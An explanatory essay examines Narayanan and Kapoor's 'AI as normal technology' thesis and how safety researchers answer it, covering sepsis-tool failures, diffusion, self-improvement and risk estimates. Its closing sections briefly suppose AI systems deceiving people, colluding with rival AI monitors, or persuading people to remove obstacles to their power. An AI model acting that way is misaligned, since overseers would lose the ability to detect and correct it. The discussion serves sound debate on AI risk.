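# AI Snake Oil and AI as Normal Technology: Narayanan and Kapoor's Case and How AI Safety Researchers Answer It

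## Who are Narayanan and Kapoor, and what do they check?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University who study what artificial intelligence can do and how far it falls short of people's claims. They became known for exposing AI products that do not work. Since April 2025 they have defended a broader position they call "AI as normal technology", which holds that AI will transform society, as electricity did, but over decades, through human institutions and under human control. They disagree with researchers who expect AI to surpass human abilities soon and fear that people will lose control of it.

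Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He earlier led a project that uncovered how companies collect personal data, and his work was among the first to show that machine learning picks up cultural stereotypes. Kapoor worked on AI at Facebook, Columbia University and the Swiss university EPFL before joining the Princeton centre as a doctoral researcher, according to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they write together. Their background is in examining software already in use rather than in AI safety, and it shapes the evidence they ask for.

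The newsletter began as AI Snake Oil, and the earliest essay in its index dates from November 2022. The book *AI Snake Oil* followed in September 2024. On 15 April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". Its reception surprised Narayanan and Kapoor, and that September they renamed the newsletter after the essay and announced a second book, due in 2027. In November 2026 they and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL (the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab).

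### Predictive and generative AI

The term "AI" causes confusion because it covers technologies that have little in common. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate this in *AI Snake Oil* by imagining a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, lorries and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries. Similarly, "AI" can refer to a chatbot or to the software a bank uses to assess loan applicants. The chatbot is generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. The bank's software is predictive AI, which forecasts what an individual will do, or what will happen to them, so that an institution can decide how to treat them. Courts use such forecasts to decide whom to release before trial, and employers use them to choose whom to hire.

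In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor call progress in generative AI "genuine and remarkable", though they judge the products of 2024 immature and unreliable. They write that predictive AI "often does not work at all".

Missing information explains part of this. A risk tool gives the same score to three defendants of the same age, with the same number of past offences and the same family history, even if one feels deep remorse, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third intends to finish the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor report that criminal risk tools do only slightly better than random guessing.

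People also adapt to a score once it matters to them. One proposed scheme for allocating kidneys would have favoured the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. This would have given people whose kidneys failed young a better chance of getting one, and so weakened the incentive to look after their kidneys. The designers dropped the scheme after consulting patients and doctors and seeing the problem. These tools are attractive because they are efficient, but that efficiency tends to remove the people who would be accountable for mistakes. When one tool predicted that an 85-year-old American would be ready to leave care in 17 days, her insurance payments stopped then, although she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help. Dutch authorities used an algorithm for over six years to look for childcare-benefit fraud. They wrongly accused 30,000 parents, and no official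 checked the algorithm's results before the accusations were made.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many of these flaws are inherent and that better models will not fix them. Their case is stronger for missing data and gaming than for the loss of accountability. No model can recover a fact that nobody recorded, and people will keep gaming any score that decides something they care about. But the loss of accountability comes from how an institution uses a tool, which the institution can change.

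The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing their work in Jotwell in June 2026, described *AI Snake Oil* as two books in one, an exposé of predictive tools and a "surprisingly bullish" account of generative models that doesn't fit the title. The distinction matters to readers from AI safety because the book applies the label "snake oil" mainly to hiring filters and risk scores, which are not what safety researchers worry about.

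### Four claims and how they fared

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in hospital, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a medical records software company, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a tool that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the alerts with the records of 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019. The tool missed sepsis in 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays where it occurred, or 67%, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

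Narayanan and Kapoor did not carry out that study, but in AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* they explained to lay readers how the seller's figures could look so much better. One of the tool's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. A patient on antibiotics for sepsis already has a diagnosis, so an alert at that point gives the doctor no new information, yet Epic's evaluation counted such cases as successes. Researchers call this data leakage, which means that the data a model uses to predict an answer includes information that gives the answer away. Of the alerts the tool did send, 88% were false alarms.

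The Michigan researchers and Epic also disagreed about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and its results complicate the claim that such flaws are inherent. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four American health systems. They measured how often the tool ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original at every site. It still raised many false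 alarms. At a setting that catches 60% of cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Better engineering therefore fixed much of what was wrong with the tool, but not all of it. Sepsis is also easier to predict than the outcomes the book is most pessimistic about, because it develops within hours or days and shows signs in blood tests, whereas a forecast of someone's career or criminal future has much less evidence to draw on. More than 100 organisations were still running the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

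In 2022 Toronto began using an AI tool instead of laboratory tests to decide when the water at its beaches was safe for swimming. The developer claimed the tool was more than 90% accurate, but on most of the days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open on the tool's advice. A tool can be highly accurate and still miss most unsafe days. If the water is unsafe one day in ten, a sign that always reads "safe" is right 90% of the time and misses every unsafe day. The useful comparison was with the daily bacteria test that the tool replaced, and the tool did worse, even though the test results came a day late.

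City officials never checked the tool's performance over the summer. When challenged, they replied that a human always made the final decision, but they did not say how often that human had overruled the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as part of a pattern, the "bait and switch" of their title, in which vendors sell full automation, then point to human oversight once the automation fails. As with Epic, the two were interpreting facts that others had uncovered. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists reports about the beaches that the *Toronto Star* and *The Information* published in the same year.

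In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation, amplified by AI, the most severe short-term risk facing the world. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan asked whether each item was meant to deceive and what it would have cost to make without AI. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned version of it to talk to voters. A video editor or voice actor could have made each of the other 39 for a few hundred dollars at most. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply, because false stories mostly reach people who already want to believe them.

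This is good evidence against the fear that cheap fakery would swamp the 2024 elections, but weaker evidence about AI and politics in general. They acknowledge that the database may have many gaps, and the replacement costs are their own estimates. A list of fabricated videos is also little evidence about the effect of chatbots that argue with voters one at a time. They did correct an overstatement in their first version, which said that most of the uses were not deceptive when exactly half were.

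The most recent of the four cases concerns the kind of AI that safety researchers study. On 19 May 2026 Google (2026) announced that a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had built a working operating system from a single prompt. The job took 93 subagents and 15,314 calls to the model and cost $916.92, and the operating system could run the video game Doom. Google also admitted that the code was not as good as what experienced developers write, and that an early run had finished suspiciously fast because the agents were consulting records of previous attempts.

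Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, examined what Google had disclosed about the experiment and did not try to repeat it. Google had not published the prompt, code or logs. It also had not defined what would count as human intervention or checked whether the agents copied one of the many student-built operating systems available online. The group credited Google for reporting the cost, which many such announcements leave out, and accepted that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

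One of their objections goes too far. They call the "single prompt" claim misleading because Google conceded that the prompt ran to "many thousands of lines". But in Google's post, that phrase appears in a passage about the standing instructions for the agent team, and Google offered the same set-up to its subscribers. Their underlying worry still stands, because nobody outside Google knows how much human effort went into those instructions or how closely they fitted this task.

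A reader can ask the same few questions about the next announcement. Did the test measure the real outcome, such as sepsis as a doctor would recognise it, or a stand-in, such as a billing code? Which data did it use, and could the answer have leaked into them? Who did the measuring, and can anybody else repeat it? Was the tool compared with chance, the old laboratory test, or what a video editor could do in an afternoon? Speaking to MIT Sloan, Narayanan also asked whether a tool that passes could cause harm even if it works. Face recognition now works very well, and he thinks that is part of why it is dangerous in mass surveillance.

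These questions show whether somebody has supported a claim, but not whether the claim is false. The difference hardly matters for a commercial product, because Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the seller and a hospital can decline to buy, but it matters more when the claim is a warning.

### What "normal" means

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They oppose the tendency of both utopians and pessimists to treat AI as something like "a separate species". They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. Arguments about the phrase often go wrong because one side attacks the prediction while the other defends the recommendation.

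Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarize the core of their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to any effect on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. People can therefore intervene at many points. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the model, so improving the model cannot remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who accepts this picture of cause and effect accepts the thesis, whatever specific effects they expect from AI. They admit that many readers find it almost tautological.

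Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean mundane, predictable or weak. As an example of AI's unpredictability, they point out that the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers. They also reject the label "AI skeptics", and they place their expectations for AI's effect on work towards the aggressive end of the range among economists.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have been most exasperated by new supporters who misread them. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that these new readers had perhaps not understood the thesis. It predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about it.

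That is consistent, but it leaves unclear what would count against the view. A footnote in the same guide gives a partial answer: the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI automates the research that produces better AI. By July 2026, Narayanan was stating this exception in the main text. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

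Some readers object that if a chief executive could hand most of a company's decisions to an AI, that AI would be far too strange to call "normal". Watters (2026) objects from the opposite direction in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators that November, arguing that the word makes AI seem acceptable and its progress inevitable. Ohm, writing in Jotwell, likes the word because it puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. *AI Snake Oil* puts the same burden on people who sell AI, but the rule fits forecasters less well, because a hospital that waits for proof forgoes a product, while a society that waits for proof of a catastrophe may get it too late.

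STABL's founding statement shows where the project stood at the end of 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology with the potential for broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society is transformed.
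- Existing institutions are a source of stability, but they need serious reform.
- Managing AI's risks takes a broad set of defences. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is only one of them, and resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected.

Kapoor and colleagues draw a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. STABL places itself in the corner that is high on both. In the corner that takes only the potential seriously, they put many AI chief executives, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. Many safety researchers will dislike being grouped with the chief executives. Some of them want a slowdown because they think institutions need time, and STABL grants that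 slowing the pace of change can give institutions valuable time.

AI 2027 is the best-known statement of the opposing view. In its scenario, AI automates its own development, becomes superintelligent and rapidly takes over. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, happened to publish it in April 2025, two weeks before AI as Normal Technology. Daniel Kokotajlo and the essayist Scott Alexander helped write it. Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI's technical progress "eerily accurate", but say it was wrong about the social effects. Alexander later wrote a long reply to them. The AI Futures Project writes dated scenarios and revises them, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider such scenarios meaningful only to people who already share the superintelligence view. AI as Normal Technology also warns readers against taking a position between the two, because each view rests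 on its own account of how technology changes society and a mixture may well contradict itself. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

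## Why do they expect AI to change society over decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on the history of electricity, computers and the internet, each of which took decades to change how people work. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide the path from a technical advance to its effects into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the broader spread of use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law.

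Every stage has speed limits, which are obstacles outside the model that slow its effects. The table lists some of them, with the example and measure Narayanan gave for each stage in slides for the World Bank.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas; the cost of computing |
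| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | The cost of errors; know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to change habits and learn the risks |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Redesigning organisations; changing laws |

Electricity is their main precedent for slow diffusion. They cite the economist Paul A. David, who found that electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

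Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of safety slowing innovation. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human in only hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produced better data, and engineers used the data to improve the software. This took over two decades because a crash can kill someone, so developers could take only slightly more risk in each round than in the last.

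In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so nothing about driving itself requires decades. They blame the delay on poor data efficiency, meaning that today's AI learns little from each hour of experience. They expect data efficiency to improve along with AI's other skills, and they see no reason why it should stop at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI will probably need experiments on people to advance medicine or economics, and that societies will rightly limit those experiments. The AI Futures Project replies that a more data-efficient AI might learn a good deal from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT already has each day.

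The reply explains how cars could learn to drive with less data, but not how a company could prove sooner that they are safe. Serious crashes are rare per mile driven, so a company needs a great many miles to show that its cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Better data efficiency would not reduce the miles needed unless regulators chose to trust an AI driver after a short test, as they do a teenager.

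### Cautious and bold adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes do the most damage. They compiled about 50 uses of predictive AI, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute much of this lag to caution about safety, which regulation often requires. Complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee, as Epic's sepsis tool did.

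The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong adopters, because hospitals and courts are among the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to negotiate a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can simply type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. Alexander, who is a doctor, says he and a growing number of his colleagues regularly do this. The AI Futures Project argues that AI spreads quickly because it is general, and similar enough to a human assistant that people can use it in their work without reorganising anything.

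These surveys show that people can adopt AI without going through their institutions, which an argument built on criminal risk scores doesn't account for. They are weaker evidence about diffusion, because a doctor who uses a chatbot still works in the same hospital, under the same rules and liability, and the 76% includes people who use AI only occasionally.

How often people use AI is also the point of the best-known calculation in the essay. A widely reported study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it:

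- Low estimate: 0.5% of hours × 0.25 = 0.125%
- High estimate: 3.5% of hours × 0.25 = 0.875%

The same study reported that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive, while chatbots cost little or nothing to try, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each. They suggest that generative AI may have spread more slowly by some measures.

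The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could set a country's tariff rates in one session with a chatbot. They suspect this happened in April 2025, because several leading models recommended a formula like the one the American government used. The government denied it, and a matching formula is weak evidence. But their general point is sound, because an average over all working hours gives a tariff decision no more weight than a birthday message.

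Both numbers in the multiplication can also rise. Fortune's *Worried about AI taking your job* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude models could be used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 44% of jobs, up from 36% in its previous report. That figure counts jobs rather than hours, so it cannot replace the 0.5 to 3.5% in the calculation. If the gain stayed at 25%, workers would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

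The calculation is also limited because it counts only the hours in which a person uses AI. AI agents can work unattended, and several can work for one person at once. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Few employers resemble Anthropic, but where agents do this much, the share of human hours that involve AI no longer measures how much work AI does.

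The AI Futures Project doubts that the average employer matters much. In its scenario, AI laboratories, governments and armed forces drive events. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. The contracts are better evidence of intent to use AI than of actual use. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, so they have no worked-out answer for one of the three adopters their opponents consider decisive.

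### Writing software and releasing it

Software engineering is a hard test for the theory because AI's abilities are furthest along there, engineers have adopted it exceptionally fast, and few regulations stand in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe the job as a sandwich: engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver a product they can answer for. AI has compressed the middle layer, which was often already a modest part of the job. A 2019 paper reported earlier findings that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study.

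Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in the lines of code written but only 30% more releases. They infer that the human work before and after the coding still limits how fast software is released. The inference is reasonable, although a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains, so a team could release as often as before and still deliver more.

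They also argue that better models won't compress the outer layers. As AI takes over some decisions, competitors can delegate the same decisions to it, so the value of human judgement shifts to harder ones. At the other end, someone has to be accountable for the product. Yet one reason they give for keeping humans there is that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to release important code without understanding it, and better models could be more reliable.

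Narayanan explained why reliability matters in his July 2026 keynote. An agent with 70% accuracy may complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm can safely give it those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably at any task three times in ten, someone has to supervise it. His group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. That helps to explain why firms have automated less than benchmark scores suggest they could. But laboratories can work on reliability as they work on accuracy, and if they succeed, unreliability will no longer slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society could still choose, through law and shared norms, to keep people accountable, but this is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

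### Intelligence and power

People who expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, think it could overcome obstacles like these. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the thing to measure is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans barely differ in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they deny that its power must increase too, because people can limit what a capable system is able to do.

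AI is also one of humanity's tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI acting alone with people working with AI, and they expect AI alone to pull far ahead in relatively few tasks. They admit that chess is one of them, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. In many other tasks, they think the world itself limits performance. Narayanan's example is the weather, which no intelligence could predict precisely a year ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. He believes a surprising number of tasks are like this and that people are already close to the limit.

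Narayanan and Kapoor also say that intelligence is ill-defined, especially across species, and that nobody can place it on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a half-joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. The AI Futures Project grants that some tasks have a ceiling, but sees no reason to expect it at the level of the best humans so far, because later experts with better methods keep overtaking them.

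Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Alexander in AI as Normal Technology in September 2025. They wrote that they had never set the ceiling at human biology, since people improve as their data and tools do, and that Alexander had treated this point as a refutation when it was central to their case.

The AI Futures Project is right about the word, because a vague boundary does not make a large difference meaningless. But Narayanan and Kapoor can give up the word and keep their argument about power. The remaining question is whether people will keep contributing something when they work with AI. In chess they no longer do, so a person working with a chess program is no stronger than the program alone. If most valuable work came to resemble chess, people who kept control would perform worse as a result, and the argument about tools would no longer help them.

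### Self-improvement and outside bottlenecks

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that any particular level of capability will bring sudden effects. Their newsletter carried an essay on this theme in May 2025, *AGI is not a milestone*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In his keynote, Narayanan argued that existing models could transform the economy even if they never improved again, but that this would take a couple of decades. Even with a better model, organisations would still have to connect AI to their existing systems, supply it with professional know-how and change the rules that forbid its use.

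He applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term that he says covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a model suggests small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps those that work, which programs have done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas go into AI. Even the stronger kind would run into bottlenecks outside the laboratory. If a superintelligence found a cure for cancer, for example, the slow part would still be the clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

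The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no single moment when everything changes. Its model has only exponential or faster growth, which is continuous but can still be very fast. This is a good reason not to take comfort from the word "gradual", because laws and organisations need years to adapt, and growth that transforms AI within months would overwhelm them even if every step were small.

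The AI Futures Project also argues that the usual obstacles to diffusion hardly apply inside AI laboratories, which face little regulation, have expert users on staff, and can use a new model at once. Once the laboratories had superintelligence, it could help remove the obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Recent figures from Anthropic bear on the first part of that argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Claude "leads" 26% of this work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. None of the work was at the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart.

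Narayanan welcomed the chart in a Substack note that month but rejected the talk of an intelligence explosion that followed it. He wrote that a researcher who delegates a task to AI has not automated it, and that a company that automates many tasks has not automated the process they belong to. Automating the process might not necessarily speed up progress, and faster progress is still not recursive self-improvement. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and he thinks AI may make this worse because researchers who use the same models will tend to have the same ideas. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify and leave them the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

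Anthropic's experience partly supports him. Human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* in June 2026. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits what the company's agents can achieve. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. But employees are trying to ease this limit by building tools to monitor the agents.

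Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much such bottlenecks slow research. Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed before its overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects that estimate and guesses that progress would double once AI made researchers work about five times as fast. Even if that guess is right, bottlenecks would absorb much of the extra speed. The remaining speedup would still matter. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an independent monitoring group judged by November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

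Narayanan and Kapoor say that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is not a crux for them, which is hard to reconcile with their concession that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In his September note, Narayanan wrote that human bottlenecks keep people in control. He fears that this control could break under "full RSI", a closed loop that no longer needs people, and he considers full RSI a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

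The disagreement is therefore about whether the obstacles will keep restraining AI however capable it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, because the obstacles consist largely of physical experiments and other people's decisions, which a laboratory cannot replace with computation. The AI Futures Project disagrees because people maintain many of those obstacles, and a sufficiently capable AI could persuade them, work around them or make itself too useful to refuse. Today's models are poor evidence either way because the dispute is about more capable systems. Better evidence may not arrive in time to help, since an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

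## What do they say about AI risk, and how do safety researchers answer?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI poses risks even though they expect it to diffuse slowly. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute discusses accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. They define misalignment as an AI acting against the intent of its developer or user when nobody meant harm. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these risks, and much of their disagreement with safety researchers is about what follows from calling it speculative.

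### Speculative risk and ungrounded probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size may be zero and research could settle whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected gaps in the measurements, which further observations filled. They think a 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it reflects how events may unfold, and more observation is unlikely to settle the matter in advance.

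Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. The scenario depends on assumptions about how AI systems pursue goals and how people deploy them, and research could show whether those assumptions hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge probability estimates of AI catastrophe, starting with a July 2024 essay on "pseudo-quantification" in AI as Normal Technology. They recognise two sound bases for a probability. One is a reference class, or set of similar past events, such as the car accidents that insurers use to set premiums. The other is a precise model, like the one that lets a poker player calculate the odds of a hand. They argue that AI catastrophe has neither, so estimates of its probability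 are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

Such figures can seem more reliable than they are. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%. Thompson notes that prediction markets gave the Democrats the same odds of winning the next presidential election. But forecasters can learn from many past elections, while they have no past case of an AI improving itself without people.

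The spread between estimates matters because it can change which policies a government should adopt. If a catastrophe would cost U and has probability p, preventing it is worth p × U. Suppose a policy would remove the danger at a cost of 0.01U. A government that puts p at 10% should adopt it, since prevention is then worth 0.1U, but one that puts p at 0.1% should reject it, since prevention is then worth only 0.001U. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the policies' effects are just as uncertain, since restrictions might even make a catastrophe more likely. They also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

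The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war fail the same tests. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. There has been only one nuclear conflict in 80 years, and a forecaster who relied on that record alone would have to ignore a president announcing an attack on live television. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

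Narayanan and Kapoor use an asteroid as their example of a speculative risk, yet its 2% probability came from a precise model of orbits, which is one of the two foundations they accept. Nuclear war is their example of a risk that is not speculative, and it has no such model. Whether a risk might turn out to be zero is therefore a different question from whether its probability is well grounded. Neither answer settles whether to act, and astronomers took the asteroid seriously enough to keep measuring it.

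The AI Futures Project compares dismissing speculative risks to dismissing COVID-19 in its early days. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" doubted the worst outcomes because the world rarely changes quickly. Predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions at that point, and people who waited for proof acted too late. One well-chosen case proves little, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. But its main point doesn't depend on the example. Someone who is deeply unsure whether a thing is dangerous has no reason to act as if it were safe.

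This only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not recommend inaction. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right, fund research on risks, and prefer policies that will do no harm if their assumptions prove wrong. They are right that one forecaster's 10% is a poor basis for a licensing law. But a poorly grounded estimate could as easily be too low as too high, and their advice gives governments little help in deciding whether to take a costly precaution that has to begin before the research is finished.

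### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since March 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and for what. Their example is phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving away passwords. An attacker can use AI to scan social media for employees of a large company who have posted personal details, write each one a convincing email, and exploit the accounts of those who respond. The attacker's own software links these steps, and only that software contains the plan. The model receives a request for a persuasive email, without the information needed to distinguish fraud from marketing.

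Training the model to refuse would also block honest marketers. If developers instead gave it enough information about users to judge their motives, they would create a new store of private data for thieves to target. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences "downstream" of the model, where the attack arrives: email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training.

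Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of the individual tasks is inherently malicious. This goes too far, since using stolen passwords is hard to mistake for anything innocent. But the claim does hold for the email, and an attacker can do the last step with other software. They also accept that alignment has made chatbots less biased and hinders casual attackers.

The AI Futures Project agrees that these defences work against ordinary criminals. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, which nothing can stop, and everyone else, whom a good password will probably stop. Everyday cybersecurity works because defenders can assume that their spam filter is not plotting against them, that the attacker has fewer resources than a state, and that no hacker can overturn the legal system. A hostile superintelligence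 would violate all of these assumptions, and intelligence agencies cannot make them either. However good its computer security is, the CIA still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies, and the AI Futures Project considers alignment the equivalent worry for AI.

The reply shows that the phishing argument doesn't apply to misalignment. Defences against misuse belong downstream because the model has no access to a person's bad intentions. In a case of misalignment, nobody has a bad intention and the fault is in the AI system, so the phishing example gives no reason to look for the remedy outside that system.

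Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the same downstream defences to limit the damage from a misaligned system. They call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one, which defenders can address by examining a model's internals and using AI to detect it. But an AI detector only helps if defenders can trust it. The AI Futures Project imagines American and Chinese AIs, each deployed to guard against the other, making a deal between themselves. It values monitoring and other controls while AI remains close to human level, because they give people time to find better solutions. After that, Narayanan and Kapoor's defences would depend on trustworthy AI systems, which alignment research is partly meant to produce.

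### Would a dangerous system fail its early tests?

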